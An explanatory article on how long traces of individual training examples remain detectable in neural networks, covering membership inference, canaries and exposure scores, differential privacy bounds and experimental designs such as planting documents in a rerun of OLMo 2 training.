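# How long individual training examples stay detectable in a neural network

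## How networks memorise examples, and how that is detected

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and changes the weights to reduce the error. The aim is a network that does well on new data, but training also leaves traces of the examples it used. An example's trace is the measurable difference that including it in training makes to the network. Researchers can sometimes show from the finished network's outputs that a particular email or photograph was in the training data. Traces matter for privacy, because the fact that a patient's record was in a medical dataset can itself be sensitive, and they matter in copyright disputes. They tend to weaken as training moves on to other data.

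### Batches, steps and epochs

The loss is a single number that measures a model's error on an example. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A low average loss over a text means the model generally gave high probabilities to the tokens in it.

Training proceeds in steps, also called updates. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient for each one, meaning the direction in weight space that raises that example's loss fastest. It averages these gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

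new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of a run, so an example tends to shift the weights further if it comes up early than if it comes up late. Most modern training algorithms also keep a running average of past gradients, so each batch continues to affect the steps just after its own, by a shrinking amount.

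An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and the number of epochs varies widely between models. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, trained image classifiers for 90 epochs of roughly 5,000 steps each, so each image appeared 90 times. Large language models often train for a single epoch, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. A text with no duplicates then gets one exposure, meaning the model trains on it once. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran one late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion weights. That stage has 23,852 steps, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens. A short document is one chunk in one of these batches,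 and thousands of other batches follow it.

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights at each training step, whatever the batch contains. Engineers use it to discourage the network from fitting quirks of its training set. In the version that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, each step multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives the factor as 1 minus the learning rate times a decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, and 10,000 such steps would by themselves shrink a weight to about 37% of its starting value. In a real run, gradients keep rebuilding the weights that reduce the loss, but whatever an old example contributed shrinks if no later batch rebuilds it. This is a reason to expect weight decay to speed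 up forgetting, though experiments are needed to determine how large the effect is.

### Why one update lowers an example's loss and later ones can raise it

For small steps, the change in an example's loss is approximately the inner product of the weight change and that example's gradient (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists of numbers). Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use this approximation in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*.

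When a training example is in the batch, the weight update includes its negative gradient. To first order, this lowers the example's loss, because the inner product of a gradient with itself is positive. The other examples' gradients may raise or lower that loss, and only they affect it once the example no longer appears in batches.

Suppose a network has two weights and a learning rate of 0.01, and example A has the gradient (3, 1). A step on A alone moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.01) and changes A's loss by about −0.10. The next batch doesn't contain A and has an average gradient of (−2, 1). It moves the weights by (0.02, −0.01), which changes A's loss by about 0.06 − 0.01, or +0.05. This undoes half of the improvement, even though the batch was unrelated to A. A batch of similar material would probably have had a gradient that pointed the same way as A's, and so would have lowered A's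 loss further.

Mircea and colleagues argue that, after the first few thousand steps of training a language model, the gradients of individual tokens are normally in systematic opposition, so improving the model's predictions of some tokens worsens its predictions of others. They call this zero-sum learning. They study training speed, not privacy, but the same conflict applies to a single old document, which the model can get worse at predicting as it improves on other text.

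A document's trace can fade without its loss rising, so measuring the fading requires comparison with an otherwise identical run without the document. For example, a document's loss might fall from 3.0 to 2.8 when the model trains on it, then to 2.70 by the end of training because the model has improved in general. If the loss in the run without the document is 3.0 at the moment of exposure and 2.72 at the end, the trace has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.02.

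### Forgetting an example and forgetting a task

The older and better-known phenomenon is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task severely degrades performance on an earlier one. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next one. The forgotten ability may not be gone, however, because a different prompt or a little retraining can sometimes bring it back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) starts from this observation.

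Forgetting an example is a narrower idea. It means that a specified attack becomes less able to detect or extract the example as training continues without it, which can happen even when the task stays the same. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy on a whole category of data may drop while individual examples from that category remain detectable. They add that accuracy may stay high because the model has learned the category well, even though nothing in the model still identifies the particular examples it learned from. A benchmark score, high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether traces of individual examples remain.

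### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) define it as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. One party trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say whether the example was in the training set. The simplest strategy is to pick a loss threshold and call every example below it a member, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses.

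A low loss is weak evidence that a model trained on an example, because examples differ in difficulty, and those differences often affect the loss far more than one exposure does. "Thank you for your email" has a low loss in any English language model, including one that never trained on that sentence. A random string of digits can have a high loss even in a model that did train on it. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss attack, which guesses that low-loss examples were in the training set, on a classifier of small photographs. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attack should be most reliable, it was correct about 48% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

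A model's loss on an example depends partly on how predictable the example is, so membership tests compare it with the loss of a reference model, which trained without the example but otherwise resembles the target model as closely as possible. If a stock phrase has a loss of 0.9 in both models, its low loss is not evidence that the target trained on it. A string of digits with a loss of 7.1 in the target and 7.9 in the reference does provide evidence of membership, even though 7.1 is a high loss.

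Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) tests whether a model trained on an example by comparing it with many reference models, half of which trained on that example. The attacker fits one bell curve to the confidence of the models that had the example and another to that of the models that did not, and checks which curve makes the target model's confidence more probable. A variant that needs less compute trains only models without the example and measures how unusual the target's confidence would be among them.

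Attacks that use reference models require a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per attack on their language models, and trained over 4,000 in all. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a more serious objection in their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, which is that an outsider cannot feasibly train a copy of a large model that differs only in lacking one text, and without that copy nobody can tell how often the attack raises a false alarm. This objection applies most strongly to claims about a particular document in someone else's model. Researchers who run the training themselves can build the missing copy, or something close to it.

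### Extraction, canaries and the exposure score

Extraction goes further than detection because the attacker gets the model to reproduce training text. Attackers usually feed in the opening of a training passage and check whether the model generates the rest. Some researchers require a word-for-word match and others accept a close one. An example that is easy to detect is not necessarily easy to extract, and Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two in their models.

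Real secrets are hard to use in tests of memorisation because it is unclear how easily someone could have guessed them anyway. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) therefore planted artificial secrets, called canaries, in the training data. A canary has a fixed format filled in at random, as in "The random number is 281265017". Nothing else in the data helps to predict the random digits, so if the model consistently rates the right ones as likelier than the alternatives, the reason is that it saw the canary in training.

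To put a number on this, the researcher lists every filling that the format allows, sorts the list from most to least likely under the model, and finds the canary's rank:

exposure score = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Suppose the canary is "The locker code is 7319". Four digits allow 10,000 candidates, and log₂ of 10,000 is about 13.3. If the canary ranks first, its score is 13.3, the maximum. At rank 40 the score is 13.3 − 5.3, or 8. At rank 5,000, the middle of the list, it is 1. Each lost point means the canary's rank has doubled, and so has the number of guesses an attacker needs. A canary that the model never trained on has a median score of 1, so the score of a forgotten canary should settle around 1, not zero.

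The score's maximum depends on the size of the candidate list, so 13 is perfect for a four-digit code but middling for a nine-digit one. A canary gets the maximum score whether it is far ahead of the other candidates or barely ahead, so a large trace can shrink considerably before the score falls. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a smooth curve to the candidates' likelihoods and extrapolating, which gives an estimate with no upper limit.

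The score is also not the probability that the model will output the text. In their example, the canary ranked first among a billion candidates, but the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0 and the canary starts with 2, so simple generation would have missed it. Recent work such as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures recovery separately from the score.

Before ranking the candidates, Jagielski and colleagues subtract the average loss under reference models that never trained on canaries. This corrects for strings that are easy to predict anyway.

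### How good is an attack?

A membership attack gives each example a score, and the attacker chooses a cut-off. The true-positive rate is the share of training examples above the cut-off, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen examples above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, summarises an attack's performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

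Average measures of an attack's success, such as accuracy, can mislead when the concern is privacy. In the LiRA paper, Carlini and colleagues compare a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else with one that is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a threat. They therefore recommend fixing a low false-positive rate and reporting how many training-set members the attack still identifies. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of training examples an attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen examples; random guessing scores 1%. Average measures and this rate can differ widely. For example, in Banaei and colleagues' strongest comparison for their main attack, the AUC was 0.767 and the true-positive rate was 3.8%.

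Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented. A procedure is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set of models, the probability that training produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times as high with one dataset as with the other, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. The standard method is to cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise to every update.

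For attacks, this means that the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1, an attack with 1% false positives can catch at most about 2.7% of members if δ is negligible. Researchers also estimate ε from an observed attack by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two rates. If 65% of the examples that an attack flags are members, and the test pool holds equal numbers of members and non-members, the ratio is 65 to 35 and ε comes out at about 0.6. Jagielski and colleagues describe one of their results this way. Such an estimate is a lower bound on the true ε, because a better attack might find more.

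### Two rival expectations

Jagielski and colleagues start from two hypotheses about an example that a model trained on early and never again. In the first, the model memorises the example, and traces of it stay detectable long afterwards, because early examples influence the first steps of optimisation and all later steps build on those. This is possible in principle because a neural network's loss has many separate low points, and a small change near the start could determine which one training reaches. In the second, the model forgets the example because the many later updates erase its effect.

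The question matters most in practice for data the model does not see again, such as a text in a single-epoch run, or all the original training data once a company starts to fine-tune the model on something else. If the second hypothesis holds, that data gains some privacy without any deliberate protection, but the data the model trained on last becomes less private.

A decay curve can distinguish the two hypotheses. It plots an attack's success at detecting a training example against the number of training steps since the last exposure to that example. Both hypotheses allow the curve to fall at first, but under the first it levels off above chance, and under the second it keeps falling to chance.

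## Choosing what counts as detectable

Whether a decay curve reaches chance depends on the attack used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues include the choice of attack in their definition of forgetting. A training algorithm (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k training steps after it last used the example, attack A's success rate is no higher than α.

Suppose a membership attack A guesses correctly 80% of the time just after the last exposure to a set of examples, 60% of the time 5,000 steps later and 52% of the time after 20,000 steps. The training algorithm has then (A, 52%, 20,000)-forgotten the examples. If a second attack still guesses correctly 70% of the time at 20,000 steps, the algorithm has not forgotten them to the same standard under that attack. The claim that a model forgets its data within 20,000 steps is therefore incomplete without an attack and a success rate.

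An example that the attack could never detect counts as forgotten at k = 0. Jagielski and colleagues accept this because they care about privacy risk, but studying forgetting requires examples the attack can detect at the start.

A success rate also describes a group of documents or training runs, because an attack on one document in one model is either right or wrong. Hayes and colleagues estimated how often their attack recognised each training example when they varied the random seed and the target model. It recognised many examples close to half the time, with an average standard deviation of 0.143, so the result for a single text could change from one run to the next.

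Differential privacy is a stricter standard than forgetting because it limits every possible attack from the moment of exposure. Exact unlearning, in which a developer erases one example's contribution after a deletion request, is stricter still because every attack on that example must fail. Forgetting in the (A, α, k) sense covers only attacks that someone has tried, allows them some success, and can happen unintentionally.

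### Four things to plot

| Measure | What it records | Value when there is no trace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss change | How much lower the example's loss is than in a run without it | 0 | Gives a size, not a decision |
| Membership inference | Share of training examples that an attack catches at a fixed false-positive rate | 1% at 1% false positives | Varies with the attack and the reference model |
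| Exposure score | How many bits easier a canary is to guess | About 1 | Needs a list of possible secrets, and has a maximum |
| Verbatim reproduction | Whether the model continues a training passage word for word | The rate for passages it never trained on | Can stay at that rate while a clear trace remains |

The change in loss is the closest of the four to the trace itself. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as the causal effect of including a data point in training. Comparing two runs that differ only in whether they include that point estimates this effect directly. In Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiment, one exposure lowered a document's loss by an average of 0.0221 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable.

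A trace of that size is far less than a model needs to reproduce a text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation as the number of bits a trained model saves in encoding a text, compared with a reference model. For a document of 1,000 tokens, 0.0221 nats per token comes to about 32 bits. If the model's loss on the document is 2.5 nats per token, encoding the whole text takes about 3,600 bits, so the trace supplies less than 1% of what the model would need to recite it, while a membership attack only has to detect the 32-bit saving.

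In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) show that the choice of test can change whether a passage counts as detectable. They trained language models on web text with planted passages, and randomly assigned each passage a number of copies from 0 to 256. The passages included 1,000-character extracts from recent Wikipedia articles. To test for verbatim reproduction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether its next 100 tokens matched exactly. In their model with 8 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, passages with 4 copies had a significantly different loss from unseen ones. Verbatim reproduction showed no difference at 4 copies, and a difference began to appear only at 16.

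Hayes and colleagues also found a gap between detecting training examples and extracting them. They tried to extract the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be training examples. Of these, 713 were training examples, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. For the easiest text to extract, the model had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of generating the right continuation per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Morris and colleagues report that some of their models had an extraction rate of zero despite a membership score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing.

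Successful reproduction is strong evidence of memorisation, but it needs a baseline too. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that extraction implies membership, since a model can only have memorised text that it trained on. But it is hard to tell memorised text from text the model could have worked out. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", which it may do by arithmetic. In their experiments on deduplicated text, the extraction rate for training passages fell as the dataset grew, until it nearly equalled the rate for passages the model had never seen and successful extraction was no longer evidence of memorisation.

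### A stronger attack can reverse the verdict

Even with the measure fixed, the number of examples detected depends heavily on the attack. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs, then ran several attacks on the same 10,000 training sequences and 10,000 unseen ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the best earlier attack identified 17.5% of the training sequences and theirs identified 66.3%.

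One attack looks only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. At those positions it measures how much fine-tuning changed the probability of the right token, then divides the total of the increases by the total of the decreases. Training on a sequence raises the probability of the right tokens even where the model still ranks a wrong token higher. Averaging over all tokens dilutes this signal, because the model predicts the easy ones well both before and after fine-tuning.

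The best attack can also change with the strength of the trace. On their largest model, Wei and colleagues tested several attacks that use no reference model, including the plain loss attack and Min-K%++, which averages over only the least expected tokens after adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each position. On passages from little-read books, Min-K%++ did better than the loss attack at 16 copies (an AUC of 0.813 against 0.732) and worse at 256 (0.949 against 1.0). The best attack could therefore change as a strong trace fades, so running several attacks at every checkpoint is safer than using only the one that works best at the moment of exposure.

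Whether a training example can be extracted depends on the attacker's prompt. Wei and colleagues planted invented biographies, each ending with a random ID number. Their models could generate the ID when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but not when it contained only the person's name.

### One document or a collection

The OLMo 2 experiment shows why a clear average effect may not be enough to identify individual documents. Banaei and colleagues compared a model trained on planted documents with a matching run trained without them. A single exposure had a clear effect on average, but the attack with the AUC of 0.767 detected only 3.8% of the documents at a 1% false positive rate.

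The average effect was 0.0221 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 across matched pairs of documents. Training shifted the whole population slightly and did not create a separate group of obviously memorised documents. An attacker limited to 1% false positives can detect only documents that stand out from nearly all the unseen ones, and few do.

Differences between types of document lowered the detection rate further. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.767 would have given a detection rate of about 10%, not 3.8%. Most of the planted text consisted of arXiv papers, and training on it also lowered the loss on unseen arXiv papers. Their loss fell by 0.042 per token on average, while the loss on posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange fell by only about 0.032, even when the model had trained on them. The unseen arXiv papers therefore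 determined the cut-off when all documents shared one. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each type, the detection rate rose to 16.5% overall, with 52% for StackExchange posts and 5.5% for full arXiv papers.

Pooling documents changes the picture, because individual variation averages out. Take a collection of documents that may have been in the training data, and pair each with a similar document that was not. The average effect is 0.71 standard deviations, and the standard error of a mean over n pairs shrinks with the square root of n. A one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) needs

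n = ((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2

pairs, where 1.64 is the number of standard errors the result must clear and 0.84 is the margin for 80% power. That rounds up to 13, the figure Banaei and colleagues report. When they repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test succeeded 81% of the time.

This result depends on well-matched documents and a close reference model. With an earlier public checkpoint as the reference, the test needs 87 pairs. Poor matching is a worse problem because adding documents does not fix it. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, all of them absent from the model's training data, and the papers looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

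### What prevalence does to precision

Precision is the share of flagged documents that were in the training data. It depends on prevalence, the share of training documents in the pool the attacker searches. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a pool of 100,000 documents contains 200 training documents. An attack that catches 3.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate correctly flags about 8 documents and wrongly flags 998 of the other 99,800, so its precision is about 0.8%. The same attack has a precision of 17% at a prevalence of 5%, and 79% at 50%.

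A stricter cut-off makes this attack less precise. At 0.1% false positives it catches only 0.19% of training documents, so the ratio of true to false alarms halves and precision at 0.2% prevalence falls to about 0.4%. Banaei and colleagues propose that anyone making claims about individual documents should report the detection rate at a low false-positive rate and the precision at a stated prevalence. They also propose that papers reporting only AUC should describe their findings as being about collections.

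### Turning attack success into epsilon

Researchers often convert an attack's success into an estimate of ε to compare it with a formal guarantee. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that differential privacy limits an attack's success at every false-positive rate, so a single cut-off is enough to give a lower bound on ε.

With equal numbers of training and unseen examples, the two groups contribute to the flagged set in proportion to their rates:

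precision = true-positive rate / (true-positive rate + false-positive rate)

A precision of 65% therefore gives a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and an ε of about 0.6. Jagielski and colleagues measured that precision on planted images ten epochs after their classifier last trained on them.

If the groups are unequal, the ratio has to be corrected for prevalence. In a pool with 5% training documents, a precision of 17% gives odds of 17 to 83. Multiplying these odds by 19, the number of unseen documents for each training document, gives a ratio of about 3.9 and an ε of nearly 1.4. A precision of 65% in a balanced pool gives a lower ratio, about 1.9.

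Jagielski and colleagues write only that differential privacy with ε ≈ 0.6 *permits* the precision they observed. They don't claim that their model has this guarantee, because a better attack could raise the estimate of ε.

The OLMo 2 results show how loose the bound can be. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the main attack's results give an ε of about 0.6. Banaei and colleagues also tried dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise. On the same model and documents, this barely changed the AUC, but it caught 2.94% of training documents at the same false-positive rate, which gives an ε of about 3.4.

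Sampling error is also a problem, especially at low false-positive rates. In that comparison, the cut-off rested on the five highest-scoring unseen documents out of 4,832, so an ε computed from it is a rough estimate. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) therefore defines an audit as a procedure that outputs a lower bound with a stated confidence, such as 95%. If that bound exceeds the ε a developer claims, the audit refutes the claim at that level of confidence, but a bound below the claimed ε does not confirm it. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software toolkit for such audits, calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the planted examples and measuring the spread of the results.

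### Average cases and worst cases

The simplest way to measure forgetting is to attack ordinary training examples from different points in the run. This gives an average-case result, which may badly understate the risk to an unusual example. Morris and colleagues predict that attacks based on loss alone cannot reliably detect the average example in most modern language models, because the training sets are so large relative to the models. The OLMo 2 experiment is consistent with this prediction, since the plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.519, close to guessing. But on the same model, an attack with a near-perfect reference and a separate cut-off for each type of document detected half of the StackExchange posts.

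The harm from a privacy leak falls on the person whose record is exposed, so Jagielski and colleagues study the worst case. They plant examples that a model can get right only by memorising them, and measure how long those stay detectable. If a strong attack fails on these examples, it can reasonably be expected to fail on easier ones too.

The inference has limits because the planted examples may not include the most exposed one, and the known attacks may not include the best. Jagielski and colleagues say that their method "cannot prove that forgetting happened", though they see no reason why stronger attacks would overturn the trends. Ilić and colleagues show that a better attack can nearly quadruple the detection rate, but this is evidence about the level of a decay curve more than its direction. Whether a better attack also changes how fast the rate falls has to be measured separately.

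## Planting test examples and building a fair comparison

To plot a decay curve, researchers need to know the step at which training last used an example and the loss the example would have had if training had never used it. Both are hard to work out from a finished model, so researchers plant examples at steps they choose and train a second model, the control, without them.

### Three ways to plant

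Jagielski and colleagues use two procedures. The first, INJECT, splits one training run into two:

1. Train on the ordinary dataset up to a chosen step and save the model.
2. Update one copy of the saved model on a batch of planted examples, once or a few times, and keep another copy as the control.
3. Continue training both copies on the ordinary dataset, which does not contain the planted examples.
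4. Run the attack on both copies at intervals and record how well it identifies the one that trained on the planted examples.

INJECT imitates training on a huge corpus in one pass or a few, where an ordinary example could come up at any step. The first point on its curve gives little information. In the image experiment, the two copies differ at that point only by the planted update, so the attack is 100% accurate whatever the settings.

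The planted batch can also leave an unusually strong trace. For their language model, Jagielski and colleagues filled one batch of 4,096 with 256 different canaries, using between 1 and 100 copies of each. A canary with 100 copies supplies about 2.4% of that batch's average gradient, 100 times the share of an ordinary text. Repeating canaries is reasonable for studying the worst case, but it overstates the trace left by one ordinary exposure.

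The second procedure, POISON, mixes the planted examples into the dataset from the start, removes them after many passes, and then continues training. The control model trains on the ordinary data throughout. Jagielski and colleagues used POISON on a speech recogniser, planting 320 canaries made of random words read by a synthetic voice and removing them halfway through a run of 100,000 steps. POISON imitates pre-training a model on sensitive data for many passes and then fine-tuning it on other data.

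The time since the last exposure is less exact with POISON because training shuffles the data, so a planted example's last exposure can come almost a full epoch before its removal. On ImageNet, the photograph collection in their image experiment, that can mean up to 5,000 steps. The method therefore suits small datasets with short epochs. When Jagielski and colleagues gave ImageNet examples ten exposures, the curves fell at about the same rate whether the exposures came all at once or once per epoch.

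A third design plants texts only during one window of training. Wei and colleagues trained six models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. Two models trained on the planted texts only in the first or second half of the run, and the other four only in one quarter of it. This imitates a developer who orders the data, for example by putting sensitive material early. The final model from the first-quarter run had not memorised the planted texts. The design needs a separate run for each window, and it gives only a range for the time since the last exposure because copies are scattered across the window.

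Wei and colleagues also tried to make planted text resemble ordinary documents. They picked a training sequence at random, inserted the text between two documents with end-of-text markers around it, and trimmed the sequence back to its usual length. Beforehand, they deleted 7,540 training documents that matched planted texts, because existing copies would have made the copy counts wrong. Texts assigned zero copies served as the non-members.

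### What to plant

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) found that random tokens, the obvious choice of canary, can be hard for a model to learn. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron company's emails using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They compared several types of 60-token canary, including random tokens, real emails, invented personal details in a fixed template, and text that Gemma generated at high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common.

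Canaries generated at the highest temperatures were the easiest to detect. Random tokens did worse with fewer than 30 repetitions, perhaps because LoRA has too little capacity to learn text so unlike the text the model was already trained on. When the model had to complete the last ten tokens of a canary, moderate temperatures worked best. An audit that uses only random tokens can therefore understate the risk to unusual but readable text.

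In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues planted synthetic texts alongside their real documents, including random tokens, shuffled text and samples from a model. The average effect was 0.0564 nats per token, more than twice that of the unseen real documents, but the AUC was only 0.645. Scores for the random tokens and model samples varied widely between independent runs, and the extreme values would have distorted any threshold set for a low false-positive rate. Banaei and colleagues left these texts out of their pooled results.

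For image classifiers, a common canary (a planted test example) is a mislabelled image, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "truck", which a model can only get right by memorising it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) recommends mislabelled examples as a default. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, canaries suited to each privacy defence had detection rates between 2 and more than 50 times higher than randomly chosen images, at a 0.1% false positive rate. One defence ranked among the most private on the whole dataset but second worst on the most vulnerable examples. Wrong labels are of little use when training ignores labels, so pictures from a different dataset made better canaries for SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images.

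The choice of test examples also affects how fast the curve falls. Jagielski and colleagues compared hard ImageNet pictures, on which a fully trained model had a high loss, with easier ones. The model forgot the easy pictures almost immediately and took much longer to forget the hard ones. A curve for hard examples therefore overstates how long typical data stays detectable, and one for easy examples understates it for outliers.

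It also matters where the secret appears in a training example. Fine-tuning often uses pairs of prompts and responses and computes the loss only on the response. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, researchers at OpenAI trained the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' queries and to end each answer to a canary query with a four-digit code. When the prompt also contained the code, the median exposure score was still below 1.2 after 64 exposures. When the prompt did not show the code, the score reached its maximum by 16 exposures. The model trained with the code in the prompt had learned to copy, and it always gave the new code when the researchers put a different one there. Because that model never learned the original code, testing it with this kind of canary would wrongly suggest that it had forgotten the code.

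A canary's exposure score can depend on the other canaries in the same run. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries planted four times had a median exposure score of 3.36 when every canary had four copies, but the median reached the maximum of 13.29 when some of the others had more copies. Wei and colleagues tested for this interference by training three models, each with only one category of planted text (copyright, privacy or benchmark questions), and the results matched those of the model trained on all three. One likely reason the findings differ is that OpenAI's canaries shared a format, so learning to recall one code may have helped with the rest. All runs used for a decay curve should have the same canaries with the same copy counts.

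Real documents avoid most of these oddities, but the model may have trained on them before. Banaei and colleagues deliberately planted some Wikipedia pages that the model had already seen. The average effect was smaller than for unseen documents, but the pages were far easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.957. Unnoticed earlier copies could therefore exaggerate how detectable one exposure makes a document. To avoid this, they searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the earlier training data for passages of 40 or more words that matched their supposedly unseen candidates, and replaced 156 documents.

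It is also worth checking that the model trains on the planted text. OLMo 2's training software ignores the loss on any chunk with a short sequence repeated many times in a row. This rule excluded 43 planted chunks, including every chunk of two documents that were each planted once, so those two documents had no influence on the model.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

Banaei and colleagues used an existing training run as their control. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which develops OLMo 2, has released the data, settings and checkpoints of a run with random seed 42. The seed fixes the order of the training data, so the researchers could reconstruct the sequence of 12.2 million chunks. They started from the same earlier checkpoint as the control and replaced 24,081 chunks, about 0.2%, with planted documents. Replacing chunks instead of adding them keeps the two runs the same length, so each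 step has a counterpart in the control with the same learning rate.

The documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. Within each source, the researchers grouped documents by length, sorted them by how well the starting checkpoint already predicted them, and paired neighbours. This produced 7,814 pairs. They chose by coin flip which document in each pair entered training.

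The measurement then takes two subtractions:

gain of a document = its average log-probability per token in the new run − the same average in the control

effect of insertion = gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner

The first subtraction removes the document's difficulty. The second removes changes that affected both partners, such as a general improvement on arXiv papers. Partners may still differ in ways the matching missed, but the coin flip makes those differences random, so they tend to cancel in the average.

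If insertion did nothing, the inserted document would be equally likely to gain more or less than its partner. Among the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents with a single exposure, it gained more in 85.4%.

Both runs have 24 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps and one at the end, and the researchers scored every document at each checkpoint. They spread the insertions evenly over the run, so a single new run gave decay curves with many different starting points. The final checkpoint alone would not have been enough, because documents inserted early leave a larger trace at first, but that trace has more time to fade. The researchers could also use the checkpoints to test the method, since a document should have no effect before it enters training. At the last checkpoint before insertion, the average effect was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero.

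The experiment measures the effect of planting thousands of documents together. Doing so moved held-out documents by varying amounts, which makes individual documents harder to identify. A run with a single planted document would not have this source of noise, so it might be easier to distinguish from its control.

### How comparisons go wrong

Many studies of existing models collect members and non-members after training, which can make the groups differ in ways unrelated to training. One benchmark uses Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members, so an attack can succeed by recognising newer topics. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that simple classifiers that never query the model outperformed published attacks on such benchmarks, including some benchmarks designed to avoid this problem.

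This kind of mismatch can look like permanent memory in a decay curve. If the non-members are newer than the members, the gap in dates does not shrink as training continues. The curve then levels off above chance even if the model has forgotten every example.

The standard check is to run an attack with no access to the model and confirm that its AUC is about 0.5. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a benchmark around this check, matching members and non-members on date, text quality and wording wherever the data allowed. For web pages selected by a quality score, they took members just above OLMo 2's cut-off and non-members just below it. They also discarded any candidate non-member with 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the training data. A classifier that used only which words a text contained had an average AUC of 0.50 across the nine types of data. When they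 deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of the attacks they tested changed by up to 0.42.

However, a classifier based on words cannot rule out a difference in difficulty, and Banaei and colleagues point out that OLMo-Detect does not match examples for difficulty. The two studies rank the same attacks differently. On OLMo-Detect, Min-K%, a simpler version of Min-K%++, has an AUC of 0.66, while Min-K%++ has 0.56. On the pairs matched for difficulty, Min-K%++ is slightly ahead, with 0.559 against 0.527.

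Another check is to run the attack on the control model, which trained on neither group. This exposed a mistake in the OLMo 2 experiment. For 278 arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues inserted text from the LaTeX source files, while the held-out partners' text came from PDFs. On the control model, the attack separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, only because the formats differed. When the researchers scored both groups in the same format, the control's AUC was 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF text, so the original result for these papers was not evidence of membership.

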